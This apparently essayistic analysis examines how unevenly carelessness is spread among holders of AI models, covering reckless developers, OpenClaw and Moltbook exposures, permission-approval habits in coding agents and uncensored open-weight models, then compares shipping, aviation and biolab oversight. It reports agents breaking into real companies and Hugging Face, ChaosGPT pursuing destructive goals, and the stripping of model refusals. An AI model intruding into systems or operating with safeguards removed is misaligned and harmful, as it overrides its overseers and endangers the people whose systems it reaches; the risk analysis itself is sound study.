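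In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contend that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On a companion page to the book, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they answer no, arguing that cutting corners often makes a company more competitive. They point to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the flight controls of the 737 MAX, a plane that had two crashes that killed 346 people. Both companies remained industry leaders, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute their conduct to pressure to get products to market sooner and more cheaply. They also cite a July 2025 headline about xAI winning a US Defense Department contract while its most advanced chatbot was still identifying as Hitler.

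Volkswagen and Boeing show that a reckless company can be competent. They don't show how often recklessness and competence occur together, because people remember scandals at giant companies but not the small firms that cut corners and went bankrupt. xAI is a closer comparison, since its model was among the leaders on the Arena leaderboard three months before the company got an F for safety. More careful developers do seem to have more capable models, but the correlation is loose enough that a company with very low safety grades can stay near the frontier.

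Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the more cautious companies are reckless, and that Anthropic looks good only because observers grade "on a curve". If they are right, the least careful developer matters less than it seems. Suppose the first developer to build superintelligence decides the outcome, and the chance of catastrophe is 99% if that developer is careless and 95% if it is careful. Ensuring that the careful one gets there first would then reduce the risk by only four percentage points. The 2026 incidents can't confirm figures like these, since the models involved were far from superintelligence and did little lasting damage, but OpenAI's missed warnings support the narrower point that a relatively careful company can fail at something basic.

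### When a careless holder need not have built the model

The incompetence argument applies only to organisations that must build a model themselves, because someone who downloads or steals the weights doesn't need the skill to build one.

Suppose a hundred organisations want a dangerous model, and ten of them are reckless. If half of the careful ones but only one of the reckless ones can build it, there will be 45 careful holders and one reckless one. If somebody then publishes the weights, all hundred can have the model, which doubles the number of careful holders and multiplies the number of reckless ones by ten. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% for each careful holder and 5% for each reckless one, and these risks are independent, publication raises the total yearly chance of a catastrophe from 9.2% to 45.3%. The reckless holders' share of the summed risk rises from 53% to 85%.

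A holder's incompetence offers little protection, because a model can do serious harm without skilled direction. No human directed the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the Claude models broke into real companies while their developer believed they were offline. An unskilled holder could cause a similar accident by giving an agent a hard task and leaving it alone.

OpenAI expects open models to be about as capable as its agents soon. If they lag by four to seven months, that would happen between November 2026 and February 2027. Most people who download such a model will not be able to repeat the July intrusion, because the agents behind it used far more computation than a single rented server can supply. Most of them will also have no security team like the one that noticed OpenAI's agents on 19 July.

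## How much freedom people give to agents and open models

OpenAI's security team eventually noticed what the company's agents were doing, but most agents have nobody watching them except the person who started them. That person may be a customer, such as a programmer using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, or a holder running a downloaded model on a rented server. These people far outnumber the developers, and each decides how much the software may do without asking.

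### How often agents act without asking

A coding agent normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can approve that one action, tell the agent to stop asking about similar ones, or turn off the requests altogether.

People give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions up to early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed instead of checking each step. This works only while somebody is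 watching, and interrupting an agent after it has deleted a file doesn't restore the file.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. These extreme turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users were more cautious.

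Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures, some of them for June 2026. Two surveys add people's own reports of their habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions.

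| Behaviour | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% | Anthropic |
| Users who have ever switched requests off, or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands | 62% | Anthropic |
| Interactive sessions that start with requests switched off | 25% | Anthropic |
| Developers who often approve at least one kind of action without close review | 64% | Wu and colleagues |
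| Practitioners who say they read requests carefully | 47.7% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Practitioners who approve by default | 20.6% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Practitioners who refuse to give blanket permission | 22.4% | Salerno and colleagues |

People therefore commonly let the agent work without asking for approval. Probably less than a quarter of people do this, because the heaviest users also approve automatically most often. More than a fifth of practitioners, however, want the agent to ask every time. Both surveys relied on volunteers, who may have described themselves as more careful than they are.

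How much independence AI agents get depends more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how independently their agents worked on eleven activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes individual choices about particular activities and measurement error. Developers who gave their agents more independence did not compensate with closer review or more safeguards. For six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others did.

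Anthropic's records of other companies' agents are more reassuring. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People took some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and could not see whether customers checked the results later.

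### What a person's approval is worth

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned suggests that users who approve an agent's every action by hand are only slightly safer than users who have switched permission requests off. The experiment used 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls "auto mode" blocked 89% of the same commands.

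If a quarter of sessions run without requests, about 90% of dangerous commands go ahead (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864). This assumes that dangerous commands come up equally often in every session and that ordinary users catch the same share as the testers did. The table compares this arrangement with two others.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that go ahead |
|---|---|
| A quarter of sessions without requests, the rest approved by hand | 90% |
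| Every session approved by hand | 86% |
| Every session under the automated check | 11% |

A better check for everybody would therefore prevent most of the damage, while persuading the least careful quarter to approve by hand would prevent very little. Accidents of this kind depend more on the ordinary standard of care than on the least careful people.

Reports of real accidents are at least consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. On the assumptions above, sessions without requests would also account for 28% of the dangerous commands that go ahead. The match may be a coincidence, since the figures cover different tools and periods.

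Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because users get more work done when they are interrupted less. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code, so real users may well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if they caught half, the automated check would still let through far fewer. In August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on most of its Claude Code subscription plans, but it can't set the default for people who run downloaded models with other software.

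### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The largest case of people giving agents freedom began in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free program that connects an AI model to a user's messages, files and online accounts. Fortune reported that its creator, the Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger, designed it to run on people's own hardware. The AI model can be one reached through a developer's service or one the user has downloaded. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub, although Steinberger had warned that "most non-techies should not install this", according to Enterprise Security Tech.

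Nobody knows how many people have installed OpenClaw, because it runs on private machines. Researchers can count only the copies reachable from the internet. There should be hardly any of these, because OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote use. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* nonetheless found 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026. On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported that the security company SecurityScorecard had counted more than 135,000.

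Later counts disagree even more. Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, according to longform.social, while *ASTELD* (2026) cites late-March checks that found over 500,000, about eight times as many, and more than 15,000 copies that attackers could take over through known flaws. None of these figures measures the danger exactly. As longform.social points out, closing the exposed connection removes a machine from the count but may not make it any safer.

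A stranger who gets into an exposed agent can use everything its owner gave it. In January, a security researcher found hundreds of open control panels, read the passwords for connected applications and got the agent to run commands with full administrative rights inside its container, the compartment meant to isolate it, according to the US research organisation MITRE (2026). Claw Times reported that a criminal offered to sell access to a chief executive's OpenClaw assistant, which kept its records in unencrypted files. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April.

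Users also extend their agents with add-ons written by strangers. *After the Party* (2026) found that the number of add-ons in OpenClaw's public registry nearly doubled between March and July. Tens of thousands contained signs that they could run commands and use the network. Useful add-ons often need these abilities, so having them does not make an add-on malicious. But the security scanners compared in the study detected only 22% to 61% of the cases they should have.

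Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch, opened in late January. The security company Wiz soon found that Moltbook's database was open to outsiders and held access keys for about 1.5 million agents. About 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. Counting agents therefore greatly overstates how many people make decisions about them, but one careless owner can have dozens of agents.

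Reactions to OpenClaw were divided. China's industry ministry warned of its security risks in February, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that most of the exposed copies seemed to be in China. OpenAI hired Steinberger the same month, and the program was to move to an independent foundation. Willison quoted another company's founder promising a version people could use "without any technical skills". OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, was easier to install and included an isolated area for untrusted code, but left that area off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

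People choosing a more established agent can't easily find out how safe it is either. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no published results from the maker's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23.

Many people also leave downloaded models open to strangers. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models in 130 countries. Nearly half had models that could use tools, for example to run code. About 23,000 of the machines (13%) generated most of the activity. They overwhelmingly ran the same few models, so one fault could affect a large share of them.

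### Models with their refusals removed

Holders of an open-weight model can go further and remove its trained refusals. Most don't need to, because other people publish altered versions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 such versions that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on home computers. About 89 new versions appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after a tool automated the work.

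The security vendor ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models whose publishers advertised their lack of safeguards, and found that they had 22 million downloads in 30 days (ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*). That is about 3,700 downloads per model, but the number of people who downloaded them is probably much lower than 22 million, since automated systems can download the same files repeatedly.

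An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 "uncensored" models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That total includes unaltered models such as Mistral 7B, which its developer released without safety training and which accounted for about 20 million of the downloads.

The alterations make models comply with far more unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that unmodified models complied with 19.2% of such requests, and 10a Labs cites the same study's figure of 74.1% for altered ones. But compliance is dangerous only if the model is capable enough to help. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had between three and eight billion weights, at most 1/350 as many as Kimi K3. Most of these models are far too weak to reproduce what the frontier models did in 2026.

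About a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, a Palo Alto startup launched a commercial version without many of its safeguards, Gizmodo reported. If open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, a customer could buy a given level of hacking skill without those safeguards five to eight months after it first appeared in a closed model.

A few publishers account for much of the supply. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' count, while 61% of the people who altered models published only one. Acting against prolific publishers can slow the spread of future models more easily than it can remove existing ones. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain available elsewhere.

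10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended altered models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or for writing malware. Chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. An AI model sorted the projects with no human check, so the 25% is rough. It is also a share of projects rather than people, and it excludes private projects.

### From ChaosGPT to working attacks

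In April 2023, soon after AI agents first appeared, an anonymous user set up one called ChaosGPT, gave it a list of goals that included destroying humanity, and let it run without asking for approval. It used Auto-GPT, an early program that turned OpenAI's models into agents. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. It achieved nothing else. The user may have meant it as a joke, but the model was too weak to carry out its destructive goals whatever the user intended.

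An agent with those goals would almost certainly still fail, but it could now do real damage along the way. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026), published in June 2026, describes an attacker who made up for a lack of skill by using agents from two leading developers. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, once completed a simulated takeover of a company network in testing. OpenAI could have closed the account of ChaosGPT's user, but nobody can cut off an altered model running on its owner's machine.

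Attackers need more than technical skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A capable agent can supply much of the technical skill and some of the knowledge, and it saves time, but it can't supply a laboratory. The threat from malicious amateurs has therefore probably grown faster in hacking, where a computer is most of the equipment, than in biological weapons.

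### Ignorance, convenience, ideology and malice

People remove limits from AI for different reasons, and a measure that works against one may be useless against another.

Many owners of exposed OpenClaw copies probably left them open out of ignorance, since they had little to gain by letting strangers in. Safe default settings help these people without requiring them to learn anything. Warnings may help less. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. People who take risks may run into more incidents, so the gap does not show that knowledge makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that hearing about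 accidents will make experienced users careful.

People who let agents act without approval mostly know the risk but find the approval requests too tiresome. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approving actions defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of their respondents said they had become less careful over time. The remedy is to make care take less effort, with automated checks or isolated environments where mistakes do little harm.

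*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

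Better defaults will not change the minds of people who oppose the limits on principle. The creator of the tool that automated the removal of refusals told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structure forever" (Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026)). The creator was also working to keep the tool available if hosting sites removed altered models. As in the unilateralist's curse, this person means well but judges the value of removing refusals very differently from most AI developers.

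The objection to refusals has some merit. According to ThreatDown, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because a commercial model's safeguards had blocked the analysis. Giving verified defenders access to less restricted models would remove one good reason for using altered ones, though it would not satisfy people who object to companies doing the verifying.

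Malice is the rarest of the four motives in the evidence, and the hardest to measure, because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded models. Michigan Public reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed, perhaps as a boast, to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Malicious users will not respond to defaults or persuasion, so protection has to come from police work, defences such as patched software, and developers that leave dangerous knowledge out of open models or do not release their models openly.

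The other three motives make malice more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. A malicious user no longer needs the skill, because people with ideological or commercial reasons publish versions with the safeguards removed. One who can't afford the hardware may be able to use a machine that its owner has left open by mistake.

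## How unevenly carelessness is spread in shipping, aviation and laboratories

Nobody has counted the careless holders of AI models, but shipping, aviation and laboratories show how much of the harm comes from the worst operators and what happens when authorities inspect them or shut them out. Port inspectors have counted badly kept ships for decades, airlines have detailed safety records, and researchers have begun to compare how countries oversee laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

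### Ships and their flags

A merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for checking its safety. Some countries register ships whose owners have no other connection with them. These registers are called flags of convenience, and they can attract owners with low taxes, cheap crews and lenient inspectors. Countries therefore also inspect foreign ships that visit their ports. Most European coastal states and Canada coordinate these inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. If a ship is too dangerous to sail, inspectors detain it until the owner fixes the defects.

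Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) ranks 69 flags by their record from 2023 to 2025. The table lists some of the best, largest and worst flags.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% |
| Sweden | 312 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
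| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

A flag goes on the black list if it has clearly more detentions than chance would produce at a rate of 7%. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, and the limit for that many inspections was 15. Tunisia had a rate of 16% but stayed off the list, because five detentions in 31 inspections could be bad luck.

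The ten black-listed flags account for 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions. The 40 flags on the white list, the best category, account for 74% of detentions because their ships receive 92% of inspections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three largest flags of convenience, are all on the white list and together account for 40% of detentions. If the ten black-listed flags matched the white-list average detention rate of 3.2%, total detentions would fall by about 17%. Lowering the white-listed flags' detention rate by 22% would have the same effect.

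Failures look more concentrated when ships are grouped by certifier than by flag. Most countries leave the detailed surveys to private companies, and Paris MoU rates 32 of these by how often inspectors blame them for a detention. The 21 companies below the top category have 7% of the inspections but 46% of the detentions. Grouping by flag hides some of the variation because each flag covers many owners, good and bad. A single score for an AI developer can also hide variation between its models, as the cheating rates of Google's three models showed.

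These figures count detentions rather than accidents. Inspectors also target risky ships, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for ships chosen at random.

### What port inspections have changed

A ship that keeps failing inspections can be banned from ports in the Paris MoU region. The Paris MoU counts 45 such bans from 2023 to 2025, 34 of them on ships under black-listed flags. Stricter rules for ships under low-ranked flags explain part of that share.

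Inspections have not produced steady improvement. The share that ended in detention rose from about 3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2025, although the number of low-performing flags stayed below its pre-pandemic level. The decline in standards is therefore unlikely to be confined to the worst flags. According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, casualties in Asia and the Pacific have fallen in line with detentions, and the region's equivalent agreement cites this as evidence that inspections work. But newer ships could have reduced both.

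Some bad ships avoid inspection. Paris MoU reports that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and that more ships now sail under "false flags", claiming a registration they do not have. Inspections may also push bad ships into other regions, but this is harder to establish. The detention rate around the Black Sea reached 9.07% in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. That is more than twice the Paris rate, but the two agreements may calculate their rates differently, and the ships trading in the Black Sea may always have been worse.

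### Airlines

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025. Its definition includes serious damage to an aircraft as well as deaths, and only eight were fatal. Average accident rates for 2021 to 2025 ranged from 0.18 per million flights for airlines based in North Asia to 9.37 for those based in Africa, a 52-fold difference (IATA, 2026).

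IATA also runs a safety audit and keeps a registry of the airlines that pass. The next table combines its rates with figures from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). The shares are calculated from the published counts and rates. The regional rows overlap with the first two rows.

| Airlines, 2025 | Accidents per million flights | Share of flights | Share of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
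| On the audit registry | 0.98 | 79% | 59% |
| Not on the registry | 2.55 | 21% | 41% |
| Based in Africa | 7.86 | 2% | 14% |
| Based in North Asia | 0.16 | 16% | 2% |

Most accidents happen to airlines that passed the audit. If the other airlines had matched their rate, there would have been about 13 fewer accidents, a quarter of the total. The audit may not explain all of the difference, because careful airlines are more likely to seek it. Airlines outside the registry also fly mainly propeller aircraft, which have almost four times the accident rate of jets.

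Deaths depend even less on the number of careless airlines, because one crash of a full airliner can kill more people than all the year's other crashes combined. Two crashes caused 77% of the 394 deaths on board in 2025. One was the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board. Air India belongs to IATA, whose members have to pass the audit. The other was a collision between an American regional jet and a helicopter. Passengers are still in far more danger with an airline from the worst region. Over five years, IATA's measure of the risk of dying on a flight was about 15 times as high for African airlines as for the world as a whole.

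### The EU's list of banned airlines

European countries used to ban unsafe foreign airlines individually. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) describes how, in 2005, an airline banned by some countries flew to the nearest airports in countries that had not banned it, and passengers finished the journey by bus. There were also several fatal crashes that summer, and the EU agreed on a common list of banned airlines.

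The Commission can now ban an airline from all EU airspace after investigating it and hearing its defence. It can also ban every airline that a country certifies if it does not trust the national regulator. Most bans use this second power. Of the 154 airlines on the list in June 2026, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 were Russian, and only six were banned individually, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026).

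Some countries reformed in response. Kazakhstan made air safety a political priority until the EU lifted its ban. Kyrgyzstan took 20 years to get off the list, and the European Commission credited it with strengthening its oversight over that time (*Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). Shortly before Kyrgyzstan was removed, its regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven (ch-aviation, 2026). But several countries that the EU listed in 2006 were still on the list in 2019.

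The Commission also points to its inspections of foreign aircraft on the ground, where the average score for safety defects fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in early 2018. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because banning the worst airlines from European airports would improve the average even if no airline became safer.

The strongest evidence that exclusion can stop bad operators comes from air cargo. In *Stemming destabilizing arms transfers*, Griffiths and Bromley followed 80 cargo airlines named in arms trafficking reports and affected by EU safety measures between 2006 and 2008. By October 2008, 53 of them had lost their operating certificates or gone into liquidation, and four more were flying under restrictions. Safety rules achieved this even though no court had ever convicted a cargo airline of flying small arms to a country under embargo.

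However, an airline's aircraft can sometimes keep flying after it loses its certificate. When the Moldovan cargo airline Aerocom lost its certificate in 2004, its planes flew under another Moldovan company's certificate until that one was withdrawn too. The head of Nigeria's aviation authority attributed about half of all accidents in African aviation to operators that moved between countries to avoid oversight. If that estimate was right, a small group of evasive operators was the main source of harm in the worst region, though not worldwide.

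An airline banned by the EU can still fly at home and to other countries outside the EU, as Traficom's *EU-imposed operating bans in air transport* explains. The ban therefore protects passengers in Europe much more reliably than it protects passengers in the airline's own country, who may have few alternatives.

### Laboratories

Laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus, operate at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment. Global BioLabs, a project at King's College London and George Mason University, scored the 27 countries that had or planned such laboratories. Seven earned a "good" overall score, according to Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven as having 'good' biosafety management*, whose headline incorrectly refers to laboratories instead of countries. Global BioLabs (2023) found that most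 planned BSL-4 laboratories would be in countries that scored relatively low on governance and stability, so differences in oversight could grow.

Gregory Koblentz, who helped produce the scores, has said that some countries built laboratories without local regulations or meaningful oversight, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Research with exotic viruses risks a deadly outbreak, scientists warn* (2023). GAO, the US government's audit office, also found that official guidance in ten G20 members varied widely in how closely it matched American practice, but it did not check whether governments enforced the guidance. Like the audits of AI companies, these comparisons measure written rules more than conduct.

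Viruses can escape from laboratories even in countries with good national rules. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle near Pirbright in southern England, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company worked with the virus on the same site. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains into waterlogged ground, and that builders' vehicles had carried contaminated mud off the site. The organisations had known that the drains needed work but had not agreed who would pay. The virus reached eight farms before the authorities eradicated it. The government department that licensed the site also funded research there, and the government later moved inspections to a separate regulator.

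Laboratories lack figures like those for ships and airlines, because no international body counts escapes alongside the amount of work each laboratory does. It is therefore unclear whether most escapes come from the worst laboratories or from the many ordinary ones. Countries that investigate and publish are also overrepresented among known cases, just as developers that search their own logs are overrepresented in AI incident records. No international inspector can close a laboratory, so the effect of excluding the worst ones is unknown.

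### Disease eradication, where the last source decides

In shipping and aviation, harm adds up across operators. Disease eradication is different because countries can't safely stop vaccinating until the virus has disappeared everywhere. One remaining source can restart transmission, however well the other countries have done.

Suppose that ten countries must each eliminate a virus, and that nine have a 99% chance of succeeding while the tenth has a 50% chance. If their chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or 46%. Even if the nine were certain to succeed, it would rise only to 50%, whereas bringing the tenth up to 99% would raise it to 90%.

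In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine was unsafe, and over the next few years the virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it. Worldwide cases of wild polio fell from an estimated 350,000 in 1988 to six recorded in 2021, but rose to 99 in 2024, all of them in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Other countries have to keep vaccinating because the virus still circulates in those two.

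Even in disease eradication, a country with high vaccination rates will have few cases if the virus arrives, so the weakest country affects whether eradication succeeds more than it affects how many people fall ill. Excluding a country is also of little use, because the virus would still circulate there. Eradication campaigns instead pay for vaccination in the places that are furthest behind.

A laboratory can also be the last source of a disease. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Ten months later, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught the virus from a laboratory in the building where she worked, and died. Vaccination and quarantine stopped the outbreak after one further, mild case.

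### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Authorities can detain a ship or ground an aircraft, and its owner cannot copy it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, banning the developer later leaves every downloaded copy in use. A careless airline that moves to another country does not increase the number of aircraft, but each download of a model adds a holder. Pathogens are a closer comparison because they copy themselves, but they need hosts, and vaccination or quarantine can cut off their supply of hosts.

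The damage from one crash is also limited. Air India flight 171 killed 260 people, including those on the ground, well above the 50 deaths in California's definition of a catastrophic AI risk. But the crash could not spread to other cities or cause further crashes. The finding that ordinary operators cause most accidents comes from fields where harm comes from many separate, limited events. If a single AI failure could do more damage than all the others combined, past averages would be a poor guide to who was likely to cause it.

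Aviation regulators have also had many failures to learn from. According to IATA, the world had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. A finished investigation can help prevent the next crash, but governments completed 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023. The rate was lowest in Africa, the region with the most to learn, at 19%. AI developers can learn a good deal from small incidents such as the break-ins of 2026, but a large enough catastrophe might leave them no chance to apply what they learned from it.

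## What the variation seen so far says about holders not yet seen

The Future of Life Institute has graded only nine AI developers, whereas port inspectors can compare flags across thousands of ships. Nor did it choose the nine at random. It started from the Arena leaderboard of 11 April 2026, considered which companies were still investing in frontier models, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Nine companies picked mainly for their strong models are weak evidence about everyone else who has one or soon will.

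### How little nine developers can establish

Suppose that the nine were a fair sample after all, and that k new holders come from the same population. Each of the 9 + k holders then has the same chance of being the least careful, because nothing distinguishes the graded ones from the rest. Since k of them are new, the chance that the least careful holder is a newcomer is

k/(9 + k).

This formula gives a 10% chance that the least careful holder is a newcomer if there is one newcomer, 53% if there are ten and 91% if there are ninety-one. If the nine graded developers are all among the thirteen frontier developers on the looser count, four remain ungraded, and the chance that one of those four is the least careful is 4/13, or 31%. The formula works whether holders differ slightly or enormously, provided no two tie, so it can't be used to estimate how much worse the worst newcomer would be.

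Another calculation concerns the share of holders who would cause a catastrophe, q. If the nine are independent draws from the population, the chance that none of them is such a holder is (1 − q)^9. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 28.3%.

Even if all nine holders were certain never to cause a catastrophe, the evidence would not rule out that as many as 28% of all holders would cause one. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true share may be close to zero. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 harmless holders, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995.

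Nobody knows that the nine are harmless, either. If each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 63% chance of a year passing without one. The nine also probably reveal less about the population of holders than nine unrelated organisations would, because they compete with one another and four of them had break-ins involving the same testing contractor.

### Why the next holders will be different

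Investors, regulators and concern for their reputation restrain large developers, but may not restrain a thief or an anonymous downloader. A secret state programme answers to its government but not to customers, courts or outside auditors.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that once some groups can build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, more and more groups will be able to, and some of them plausibly won't be cautious. If the others refuse to cut back on safety, the least cautious groups may hold a growing share of the strongest systems. Carlsmith adds that more responsible groups tend to have more money and talent, which works against this trend. That tendency helps only among holders who have to build the model themselves.

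The first formula can allow for such differences. If each newcomer is likely to be as careless as the worst of m developers, each newcomer counts m times, and the chance that the least careful holder is new becomes mk/(9 + mk). If m is below 1, newcomers are more careful than developers. For example, when m is one fifth, the worst of five newcomers is likely to be only as careless as a single developer.

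| Newcomers | More careless (m = 5) | Same population (m = 1) | More careful (m = 1/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 85% | 53% | 18% |
| 91 | 98% | 91% | 67% |

With 91 newcomers, the least careful holder is probably one of them, even if newcomers are typically much more careful than developers. This would be true unless there were only a few newcomers or they were extremely careful.

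However, the least careful holder is not necessarily the most dangerous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calculates the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the severity. Most people who download a model never attempt such an attack. The paper also quotes the think tank CNAS's observation that terrorists and other nonstate groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, but with little success because the weapons are so hard to build and use.

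The danger from a large group of holders can grow quickly even if its members stay the same and are no less careful than before. Suppose 10,000 people download a model, one in a thousand of them attempts an attack in a given year, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Those ten attempts produce about a 1% chance of a catastrophe that year, a fifth of the risk from a single holder with a 5% chance of causing one. If better models made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the group's chance would rise to nearly 10%.

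Some new holders may also be more careful than the developers. A bank or hospital can run a downloaded model on a machine with no internet access, for a few named staff, under professional rules that AI companies don't face. A government laboratory may have decades of practice at guarding secrets. But Wu and colleagues found in their survey of developers that sensitive work does not guarantee careful habits.

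Studies that consult experts have mostly not asked how risk varies among holders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about seven types of actor, including developers, deployers and users. The experts rated how vulnerable each type was and how responsible it was for reducing the risks, not how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closer, because it models several kinds of attacker separately. But suitable experts were scarce, so human experts estimated how much AI would help in only one of its risk models, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. The estimates for the other risk models came from language models.

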